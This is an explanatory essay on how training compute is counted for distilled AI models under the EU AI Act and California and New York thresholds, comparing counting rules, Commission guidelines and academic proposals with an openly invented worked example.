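# Should a distilled AI model inherit its teacher's training compute under regulatory thresholds?

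## How distillation works and what compute thresholds count

Knowledge distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller, and developers use the method because small models cost less to run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union, California and New York attach legal duties to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Distillation makes the student's training compute hard to define, because some of the computation behind its abilities went into training the teacher.

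Suppose a company trains a large language model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold above which the EU presumes a model ranks with the most advanced. The company then uses this model to teach a smaller one, whose own training takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth as much. The smaller model scores a few points lower on the usual tests, but only the large one exceeds the threshold.

The company is invented, but the proportions are plausible. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to an essay by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. But DistilBERT was only 40% smaller than its teacher, so the figure is a poor guide to students a tenth of their teacher's size. Leading developers now distil routinely. Meta, for example, used a larger Llama 4 model called Behemoth to help train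 the small and mid-sized models in that family.

### Three ways to distil a model

A language model processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to raise the probability of the token that comes next in human-written text.

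Logit matching replaces that single right answer with the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Both models read the same passage, such as "The largest city in Australia is". The teacher might put 85% on "Sydney" and 12% on "Melbourne", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Training then penalises the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, usually with the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Human-written text would have supplied only "Sydney", but the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels when they serve as training targets, also show that "Melbourne" is a near miss and "Tuesday" is nonsense. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, gave distillation its name and standard form. The UK government's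 guide to distillation, *AI Insights* (2026), points out that the method works best when the teacher spreads its probability widely. If the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token each time, the student learns little more than the right answer.

Logit matching requires the teacher's logits, which in practice mostly means having the teacher's weights, its trained parameters. Companies that sell access to a model through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies, tend to return only text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading tokens. So logit matching suits a developer that owns its teacher or has downloaded one with public weights. A developer with the weights can also train the student to copy the teacher's internal activations. For logit matching, the two models should also share a vocabulary, or the developer has to map one onto the other.

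Fine-tuning on the teacher's text is cruder and much easier to arrange. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects the replies and trains the student on them. If the teacher writes out its reasoning before it answers, the developer can include those reasoning traces, and the student learns to produce them too. The recipe in *AI Insights* is for a narrow task and starts with 2,000 to 5,000 prompts that resemble real use. The developer records the teacher's answers and reasoning, checks about a tenth of them and trains the student. The developer then looks for the student's weak spots and collects more examples from the teacher to address them, over two or three rounds. A developer seeking general ability would want far more text.

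A company can distil a teacher model through an API, although the provider can make this harder by hiding or summarising the model's reasoning traces. The company may therefore know nothing about the teacher's training, which makes it hard to report the teacher's compute if a regulator asks for it.

Both methods usually train the student on text it did not write. In use, the student has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to a context its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own responses. The student responds to a prompt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token in the response. Training makes the student less likely to produce the tokens that the teacher rated unlikely, and the cycle repeats with the updated student. The developer again needs the teacher's weights, or an unusually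 permissive API that returns the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write. With a text-only API, the developer can still have the teacher grade or correct each response in words, but this feedback is coarser.

### Student, generation and teacher compute

Epoch AI splits the compute behind a distilled model into three parts: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce logits. The same split works for all three methods if the third part, generation compute, also includes running the teacher to write text and score the student's attempts. A student that starts from a trained base model also has that model's compute behind it. The base model differs from the teacher because its weights become the student's starting weights.

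Training a language model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission uses this formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Running a token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training also works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. Generation uses only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × P × D operations, where D is now the number of tokens the teacher processes. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are used for each token, so P should be the number of active parameters. These formulas are approximations that leave out, for example, the extra computation for very long inputs.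 The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

The invented company's teacher is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 100 billion of them active, and it trained on 20 trillion tokens. The student has 10 billion parameters, all active, and learns by logit matching on 5 trillion tokens. The teacher also processes each of these tokens once.

| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
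| Student compute | 6 × 10 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Generation compute | 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 1 × 10^24 |
| Teacher compute | 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Running the teacher takes over three times as much compute here as training the student. When the teacher processes every training token once, the ratio of generation compute to student training compute is 2 × P(teacher) to 6 × P(student), so generation takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times the student's active parameters. Together they use 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Generation alone would reach that threshold only if the teacher processed 50 trillion tokens, two and a half times the number it was trained on.

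If the company had instead fine-tuned a base model on the teacher's text, generation would have added little to the total compute. Suppose the teacher generates 4 million reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each and the company keeps the best million. Generating all of them takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP, and training the student once on the ones it keeps takes 6 × 10^20. Pre-training a 10-billion-parameter base model on 5 trillion tokens would have taken 3 × 10^23. Real cases can fall in between: Epoch AI puts the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25% of that model's pre-training compute, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example. Counting generation compute will therefore seldom change whether a student crosses a threshold, though counting the teacher's training compute often will.

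### What the thresholds trigger

The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act. A model above it that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, counts as a general-purpose AI model unless there is evidence otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the model's provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The threshold is only an indicator, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, while a broadly capable model below 10^23 FLOP is. For this threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's own parameters, which excludes compute used to train a teacher or generate training data.

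Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and noted that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of the Act from late July 2026, which includes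 that year's amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold. Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP have to publish information about how they handle severe risks and report serious safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, used the same figure, but President Trump revoked the order and California's governor vetoed the bill. The invented teacher, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed the EU's upper threshold but fall well below the one in the two state laws.

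### Why regulators use compute

When developers train a model with more compute, parameters and data, its prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Its ability to do useful or dangerous things also rises, but less predictably. Compute is therefore a rough proxy for ability, and a regulator can know it before anyone has tested the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, adds several practical advantages. No one can train a model without compute. It is a quantity, so it leaves less room for argument than a judgement about danger. Developers can estimate it before training, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Because frontier training costs millions of dollars, a high threshold also leaves academics and small firms unaffected.

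Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss having developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A notice that early could not be based on a capability test, because there would be no model to test yet.

The AI Act's recital 111 describes cumulative compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the Commission's guidelines call training compute an imperfect proxy. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms improve capabilities as much as doubling training compute every nine months would, and many of the techniques that developers apply after pre-training improve them as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

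Distillation and better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability in different ways. A better algorithm lowers the compute that an ability requires, while a distilled model relies on compute that was spent on another model, and the dispute is about which model's total should include it. Counting only the student's compute is practical because the developer knows the number and can document it, but that number understates what the student can do. Adding the teacher's compute may restore some of the link, depending on how much ability passes from one model to the other, but the student's developer may have no way of knowing how much compute the teacher used.

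### A first filter or a final status

How much a miscount matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If crossing it only triggers an examination, overcounting compute means the developer must notify the regulator and do some testing, after which the regulator can clear a harmless model. Undercounting is the worse mistake, because nobody examines a model that stays below the threshold. The regulator can therefore count generously. But if crossing the threshold settles the model's status, a generous count could impose the full set of duties on a weak student merely because its teacher was very large, so the regulator would need a count that tracks capability closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favors using the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. Epoch AI likewise suggests that compute could identify the models that deserve scrutiny,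 without claiming that it predicts exactly how capable they are.

The EU's 10^25 threshold falls somewhere in between. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. For a distilled student, the natural evidence would be benchmark results well below those of the best current models, and the Commission has said that it will judge models against the advancing frontier rather than a fixed level of ability. The provider bears the burden of proof, safety measures do not count as grounds for an exemption, and the duties apply while the Commission decides.

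The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The Act can therefore cover a strong student model with little compute of its own, if someone identifies it. In California and New York, the 10^26 figure is part of the definition of a frontier model, and a developer has no comparable procedure for arguing that its model should not count as one, so a mistake in counting compute is harder to correct.

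### Four counting rules

Proposals for regulating distilled models come down to four rules, which give different results for the hypothetical student. A student-only count includes just the student's own compute, 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A generation-inclusive count adds the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it, for a total of 1.3 × 10^24, and is close to what the Commission now does at the 10^25 line. A developer-wide count includes all the compute the developer used upstream of the model, including on its own teachers. This raises the total to 1.33 × 10^25 and puts the student over the EU's line, although it would have stayed under if another company had trained the teacher. Under inherited status, the student is regulated because its teacher is, however little compute the student used.

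## The case for leaving the teacher's training out of the count

The student-only and generation-inclusive counts both leave out the largest figure in the example, the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher. A defender of either count can accept that the student benefits from that training. They can still argue that a legal threshold has to rest on a number the reporting company can work out, and that nobody has a sound way to decide how much of a teacher's training should count towards a student's total.

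### A number the company can work out

A developer can calculate its student's compute with the 6 × P × D formula. It can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed they reached.

Generation compute is harder to estimate when somebody else runs the teacher. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that measuring by hardware only works for hardware the developer controls, which rules out closed models behind an API. The developer then has to guess the teacher's number of active parameters. But even if the teacher that wrote the 4 million reasoning traces in the earlier example had ten times as many active parameters as the developer guessed, generating them would have taken 8 × 10^22 FLOP instead of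 8 × 10^21, which is still under a hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

A wrong guess about the teacher's training compute does much more damage. If a closed model could have taken anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, adding its compute makes the student's status depend on the true figure. If the student's developer guesses wrong about that figure, which another company keeps secret, it risks a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

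But this argument only covers teachers that belong to someone else. The company in the example trained its own teacher and knows the 1.2 × 10^25 figure. Defenders need another argument for leaving that compute out too, and the best one available is comparability.

Suppose two companies train identical 10-billion-parameter students on the same text from the same teacher. One company owns the teacher and the other pays to use it. A student-only count treats the two companies alike, whereas a developer-wide count would put only the teacher's owner over the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues raise a similar concern about synthetic data, arguing that a measurement rule should not draw an artificial line between companies that generate the data in-house and companies that acquire it elsewhere. A generation-inclusive count can also treat the two companies equally, but only if the buyer includes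 the forward passes the seller ran.

### How much of the teacher belongs to the student

Erben and colleagues also argue that, even with complete transparency about how every model was made, it would be exceptionally difficult to determine how much the compute used to train one model had improved the data it produced for another. If someone did measure the improvement, they still see no reliable way to convert it into a number of operations.

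The point about conversion seems too strong. One can estimate how much more compute the student would have needed to reach the same scores without a teacher, and research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* already expresses the gains from other post-training techniques this way. But each estimate requires a set of comparison runs and would probably vary by benchmark. A company would probably struggle to produce one in the two weeks it has to notify the Commission.

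Adding all of the teacher's compute avoids the conversion but probably counts too much. The student in the example would have a total of 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than its teacher's total, although it scores lower. If the teacher had learned from an earlier model, regulators would also have to decide how far back to count.

Another argument is that model-written text is like other training data. Developers do not count the effort that went into human writing, and web crawls now pick up unlabelled model-written text. Erben and colleagues note that it is difficult to audit a dataset for synthetic text and guess which model wrote it. They add that a developer can store generated data and use it later for entirely different models, so producing it looks more like building a dataset than like training. Their example is Ultrafeedback, a set of rated model answers that drew on 17 models,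 many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. If teacher compute counted, a developer who trained on Ultrafeedback would have to account for all 17.

Comparing a teacher's outputs to ordinary data works reasonably well for text that a developer happens to collect. It works less well for a million reasoning traces that a developer ordered from a particular model because that model was good at reasoning. It hardly works for logits, because no web crawl contains a teacher's probabilities for a hundred thousand possible tokens at every position, and a developer has to obtain them deliberately.

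### What the industry proposed

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from a consortium of leading AI developers, is an early industry statement on what to count as training compute. Two of its principles are relevant to distillation and synthetic data, though it mentions neither. The Forum would leave out discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It would also count models separately if their developer never trained them together, even when they work as one system, such as a chat model paired with a separate model that filters unsafe replies.

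A teacher whose parameters stay fixed while it teaches is also a separately trained model, so the brief is more naturally read as supporting its exclusion. The analogy is imperfect because a safety filter does not change the chat model's weights, whereas a teacher is meant to shape the student's. The reason for excluding discarded branches also fits teachers badly, since much of what the teacher learned ends up in the student. The Forum was trying to make measurements consistent and probably did not have this dispute in mind.

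*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines, goes further and asks the Commission to leave generation compute out of the count as well. The document appears in the German parliament's lobby register and names no author. Its first reason is that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mixture, so the compute spent generating data has no direct connection with the data the model sees. Its second is that isolating the compute behind the parts of a dataset that may be synthetic is technically infeasible.

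These are real difficulties for a rule that counts only the samples a model trained on. They are smaller under the Commission's rule, which counts everything the teacher generated to train the model, used or not, because a company running its own teacher then needs only the total number of tokens the teacher processed. The rule is still hard to apply for a company that buys a finished dataset, since it may not know how many samples the seller discarded.

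### The Joint Research Centre study

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, recruited Erben and colleagues, among other outside experts, to advise on the AI Act, but their study does not represent the Commission's position. They recommend an "inclusionary-by-default" approach, in which all potential components of training compute count unless a rule exempts them. But this default covers only computation that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's parameters.

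For doubtful cases, they ask whether the computation directly updates the final model's parameters, and whether it creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. If either is true, the computation counts.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that learned by playing against itself, shows why the question about the model's state matters. Its developers used a search procedure to pick strong moves, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move. Training the network on the result took only about 10^11 FLOP, so nearly all the compute went into producing training data. Erben and colleagues count the search compute because the data depended on how well the network played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different network.

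They would instead leave reusable synthetic data out of the count altogether. If the teacher is frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change, they count the compute used to run it but not to train it. They count the training of both models if the two keep learning from each other. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves in response to the other.

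Erben and colleagues' treatment of frozen teachers conflicts with their two questions. They list soft labels from a teacher as an example of a process that depends on the student's state. In ordinary logit matching, however, the teacher processes a fixed body of text, and its probabilities for the word after "The largest city in Australia is" are the same whether the student is untrained or nearly finished. Running the teacher does not itself change the student's parameters either. Since the answer to both questions is no, the 10^24 FLOP of generation compute in the example should not count under the study's test, but the listing of soft labels implies that it should.

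One possible defence is that developers usually run the teacher alongside the student, which makes its work part of the training loop. One practical reason they do this is that storing the teacher's full list of probabilities for 5 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per number, would take about an exabyte (a million terabytes). But a developer can keep only the 50 likeliest tokens at each position, which takes a petabyte or two, and then train a whole family of students on the stored numbers. It would be odd to count the teacher's work if it computed these probabilities during training but not if it computed them a month earlier.

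Erben and colleagues themselves treat this choice as unimportant when they count the compute used to train Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers used pairs of better and worse answers to teach the model which to prefer. This method needs the probabilities that a frozen earlier copy of the model gives to each answer. The study counts the compute for these probabilities whether the developer stores them or computes them on the fly, because they are useless for training any other model. The amount is trivial, about 5 × 10^20 FLOP against 4 × 10^25 for the original model. A teacher's soft labels, by contrast, can train any student with the same vocabulary.

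If the two questions are applied faithfully, the teacher's work counts in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores responses the student has just written, but not in offline logit matching or in fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The study's annex lists the attribution of compute in distillation as an open challenge, which is close to an acknowledgement of this problem. The reason given is that distillation, unlike synthetic data, typically gives the student direct access to the teacher's logits or internal representations.

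Leaving the teacher out would also make it harder to detect companies that under-report their compute. To catch them, Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A successful distilled student would fit that description. If the rules exclude the teacher's compute, an honest report on the student will look much like a dishonest report on another model, and the regulator will have to investigate to tell them apart.

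### From recital 111 to the guidelines of July 2025

EU law defines cumulative compute partly by purpose. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, the total covers whatever a developer does before release to make the model more capable, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Erben and colleagues concede that this wording is hard to reconcile with their wish to leave synthetic data out of the count.

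The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft released for comment in April 2025, followed the recital closely. Under the draft, compute counted if it was used for activities that formed part of a model's training or fed directly into it, such as synthetic data generation, with no exception for public data. A developer whose data came from another company's model could use a reasonable estimate if it documented the method. The compute behind any existing model whose parameters went into the new one also counted.

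The draft left open whether a teacher's training would count, though its wording slightly favoured exclusion. Training a teacher could be said to contribute to training the student. But the draft never mentions distillation or teachers, and in its discussion of synthetic data the AI Office asks only for the compute used to generate the data. The draft's sentence on existing models concerns their parameters, which a student trained from scratch does not reuse.

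The final guidelines settle the point. The European Commission starts from a broad rule, under which providers should account for all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the provider must include the forward passes that generated it, discarded samples and all. When a teacher writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission then lists compute that a provider need not include:

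- compute for generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluation and other purely diagnostic work
- research that helps only through the lessons humans draw from it
- training of "parent" models used in distillation
- training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputation that only saves memory

Most of these exemptions fit the broad rule. Diagnostic tests and recomputation add nothing to the model's capabilities, and exploratory research benefits the model only through people. Parent models fit less well, because their training contributes to the student's capabilities without a human in between. The Commission explains its exemption for public data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but not its exemption for parent models. It says that between April and July it drew on advice from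 the public consultation, a presentation to the member states, and the Joint Research Centre's experts. The parent-model exemption matches what Erben and colleagues recommended for frozen teachers, so their advice may have been decisive, but the Commission does not say so in the guidelines.

The rules for the same activities changed as follows:

| Compute spent on | Erben and colleagues | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
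|---|---|---|---|
| Running a teacher for soft labels | Counts | Probably counts | Counts under the general rule |
| Generating private synthetic text | Excluded if reusable | Counts | Counts, with discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic text | Excluded if reusable | Counts | Excluded |
| Training a frozen teacher | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Training weights that the model starts from | Counts, but only the largest model if there are several | Counts | Counts |

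Another passage in the guidelines, however, could lead a reader to conclude that a distilled student is a later stage of its teacher and carries the teacher's compute with it. In the section on a model's lifecycle, the European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore takes a broad view of what a "model" is, and treats all development by the same provider after a large pre-training run as part of the same model.

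That conclusion does not hold for a student trained from scratch. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. The student in the example has its own such run, on 5 trillion tokens, and therefore its own lifecycle. The April draft stated more plainly that a further large pre-training run by the same developer produces a distinct model. The lifecycle passage determines which versions belong to one model. The annex determines what counts toward that model's total, and it explicitly excludes parent models, even where the parent and the student are the same model. In that case, the exclusion has to mean that teaching the student is no reason to count the parent's training, which still counts as the model's own. Otherwise a developer could leave out the entire training of a model that learned from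 its own outputs.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. A court that took recital 111 at face value might find it hard to exempt the training of a very large model that a company built mainly to teach a smaller one and never sold, because that training looks very much like an activity intended to enhance the smaller model's capabilities. The exemption is easier to defend for a teacher that the company built as a product in its own right.

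### Inherited weights and taught lessons

A student can also get a larger model's abilities by reusing some of that model's weights. In pruning, a developer removes part of a trained model, such as whole layers, and trains what remains to recover the lost performance, often with the original model as its teacher. Under the guidelines, a new model's training compute includes the compute used to train any existing weights that it contains or starts from.

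Suppose the invented company prunes its teacher down to 10 billion parameters and retrains the result on 5 trillion tokens by logit matching. The student compute and generation compute are the same as before, 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in all. But the total now also includes the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original weights, which brings it to 1.33 × 10^25, over the EU threshold. A student of the same size that learned from the same teacher but started from random weights has about a tenth of that total, even though the two could have the same scores on every test.

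Pruned models and taught students are treated differently because the earlier training directly set the parameters that remain in a pruned model, whereas a taught student's parameters all come from its own training run. This distinction is easy to apply, since a developer knows whether it started from existing weights, but it is a poor guide to capability. It also gives a company close to the threshold a reason to train a new student instead of pruning an existing model, which would usually use more compute but let the company report less.

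Erben and colleagues describe a related problem with models that combine several existing ones. Adding up the compute of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would give 10^26, although the combined model might be little better than the best of the ten. They suggest counting only the largest model's compute, and acknowledge that a company could exploit this to hide compute. The European Commission instead counts the compute used to produce all the weights that go into the combination. It seems to have been more willing to risk overcounting when models are combined than when one is distilled from a teacher.

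### The one-third rule for modified models

The contrast between pruning and teaching changes again when another company does the pruning. The European Commission does not think everyone who modifies a model should take on a provider's duties. Under its indicative test, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original presents systemic risk, the modified version is then presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and its new provider must notify the Commission.

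The Commission considers a relative threshold sensible because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one. The April draft had set fixed amounts at a third of the relevant legal threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the final rule allows ten times as much compute for modification as the draft did before the duties pass to the modifier.

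Suppose the invented company publishes its teacher's weights, and a second company prunes and retrains the teacher with the same 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of the teacher's compute (4 × 10^24 FLOP), so the second company does not become a provider if the Commission treats pruning as a modification. The same 10-billion-parameter model can therefore be made in four ways, with three different results.

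| Who makes it, and how | Relevant figure in FLOP | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's owner, taught from scratch | 1.3 × 10^24 in total | Ordinary general-purpose duties |
| The teacher's owner, by pruning | 1.33 × 10^25 in total | Systemic-risk duties |
| Another company, taught from scratch | 1.3 × 10^24 in total | Ordinary general-purpose duties |
| Another company, by pruning | 1.3 × 10^24, against a limit of 4 × 10^24 | No provider duties for the modified model |

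The first company remains the provider of the original model and has already had to assess its risks, which makes the last row less strange than it looks. The Commission reasons that small modifications do not change those risks enough to need a new assessment.

That reasoning is weaker for a company that fine-tunes a small base model on a much stronger teacher's text. Suppose another company downloads the 10-billion-parameter base model from the earlier example, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train. Training it on a million reasoning traces takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the original compute. Adding the compute for generating the traces brings the figure to about 3%, still far below the third used in the indicative test, so the company has no provider duties under that test. The base model's provider, meanwhile, had no reason to assess abilities that came later from somebody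 else's teacher. The guidelines base the duty on a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk and treat the compute figure as an indicator, so the Commission could in principle apply the duty below a third. It can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

An additional test in the April draft would have caught some of these cases. A company that modified a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original compute and the modification together exceeded that figure. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* objected that a tiny change to a model just under the threshold could burden a small company, and that developers might avoid minor safety improvements to stay below it. It also noted that modifiers might not know the original compute, which providers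 would have to disclose to regulators but not to customers. The final guidelines do not contain this test. If a company now adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the company does not become a provider because the modification uses less than a third of the original compute.

The European Commission sets a default limit for modifiers who do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. This weakens the argument that a rule cannot depend on a figure another company keeps secret. A similar default could work for teachers if the student's developer at least knew whether the teacher was above the threshold. It would be cruder, though, because the modifier's default only sets a limit for compute that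 the modifier can measure, whereas a teacher's default would make up most of the student's total.

### Publishing the data removes its cost

The exemption for public synthetic data can let a company bring a model under the EU threshold by publishing the text it trained the model on. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training a student and another 3 × 10^24 on using its teacher to generate 15 trillion tokens of training text. If the text stays private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is over the threshold. If the company puts the text online, the total falls to 8 × 10^24, although the model is the same.

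The Commission's reason for the exemption is sound for a developer who downloads text from the web and cannot tell which parts a model wrote. That reason does not apply to the company that generated the text, which knows what its teacher model produced and how much compute that took. The exemption does not say who must have published the data or when. A narrower exemption could have covered only data that developers obtained from public sources, and still required the company that generated the data to count the compute for its own forward passes.

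Publication lets regulators and researchers inspect what the student learned from, but it also lets every other developer train on the same material without adding the compute used to generate it to their own totals. When the dataset contains strong reasoning traces, the exemption therefore rewards developers for the step that spreads the teacher's abilities most widely. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of cumulative compute will encourage designs that comply on paper while escaping its purpose. Developers can exploit this exemption without a new design, simply by publishing the dataset.

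Few companies are likely to use it for that reason alone. They would be giving competitors an expensive dataset, and the saving only matters to a student already close to the threshold. The student in the original example, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would stay below 10^25 without the saving, because the compute that could have put it over the threshold was spent on its teacher.

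## The case for counting everything a developer spent upstream

The company in the example used 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP to train its teacher and student together, but under the European Commission's guidelines it reports about a tenth of that for the student. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls this the distillation loophole and argues that companies that want a small total will shift compute into any activity a rule exempts. Training a teacher is particularly well suited to this because a student can learn from a teacher's outputs with much less training than it would otherwise need.

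The three work at MIT, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk. They propose seven principles for accounting standards. Under the most important one, a developer counts all the technical costs and compute it actually spent upstream of the final system. That includes data curation, the training of its own teachers, discarded branches of a model (which the Frontier Model Forum would leave out) and recomputation (which the Commission leaves out). Casper and colleagues read the Commission's 2025 draft as counting teachers too, but the final guidelines do not count them.

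### Purchases, partners and open resources

If only in-house work counted, a company could lower its compute total by buying work it would otherwise do itself. Casper and colleagues therefore count purchases, outsourced work and queries to other companies' models through an API. An API query adds the compute the provider used to run the model. It adds the compute used to train the model only if the two companies are formal partners.

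Formal partners count as a single developer, which stops two firms from splitting a project so that each stays under the threshold. The invented company would still have to count the teacher's compute if a partner trained the teacher under a joint agreement. But an ordinary customer who bought the same soft labels would stay under the EU threshold, so regulators would have to look closely at commercial deals that are almost partnerships.

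Another principle exempts open resources that a developer gets for free. Casper and colleagues give two reasons: records of their development are often incomplete, and anyone can already use them, so they set a baseline of ability that takes no effort to reach. The second reason is fairly convincing when the student is weaker than its open teacher, since anyone who wants the student's abilities can download the teacher. It is less convincing when the teacher needs a rack of servers and the student runs on a laptop.

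This exemption creates its own loophole, because a developer could publish a partly finished model and then build on it as though someone else had made it freely available. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to keep counting anything the same developer released within, for example, six months before the new model's development began. If the invented company published its teacher in January, the teacher's 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would still count if work on the student started in March, but not if the company waited until August.

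Few companies would probably wait seven months just to reduce their total, because a delay that long is a serious disadvantage in this field and competitors could distil the teacher in the meantime. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no waiting period.

### Safety work, estimates and separate triggers

A developer close to a threshold might skip safety work if that work counted toward it. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or testing for national security risks. The exemption would not cover work that also makes the model more capable. Running a teacher to write example refusals might qualify, but not if the run also produced solved mathematics problems. Companies have a reason to label ordinary improvements as safety work, so each exemption needs a justification that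 an auditor can check.

Developers may estimate compute they cannot measure. For API queries, Casper and colleagues suggest working from context and the market price of compute, but prices can be a poor guide. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Epoch AI judged it roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60. The 4 million reasoning traces in the earlier example come to 40 billion tokens, which would have cost $88,000 from DeepSeek and $2.4 million from OpenAI. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's markup. A developer who inferred compute from price could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than twenty, though generation usually takes too little compute for the error to move the student across the threshold.

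Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised report that describes each activity, shows the calculation and justifies every estimate and exemption. This would help regulators find errors and would make companies more careful. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it would also add to the regulatory burden and give more people access to sensitive information.

They want cost and compute to trigger duties separately, because a company can trade one for the other. Model-written data takes a lot of compute and little money, while human-written data takes a lot of money and no compute. A cost trigger also helps when a company buys a teacher model's outputs, because the buyer knows the price even if it doesn't know how much compute the seller used. That price probably includes some of what the seller spent on training the teacher. However, their definition of development leaves out human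 labour, so the cost trigger would work better for human-written data that a company buys than for data its own staff write.

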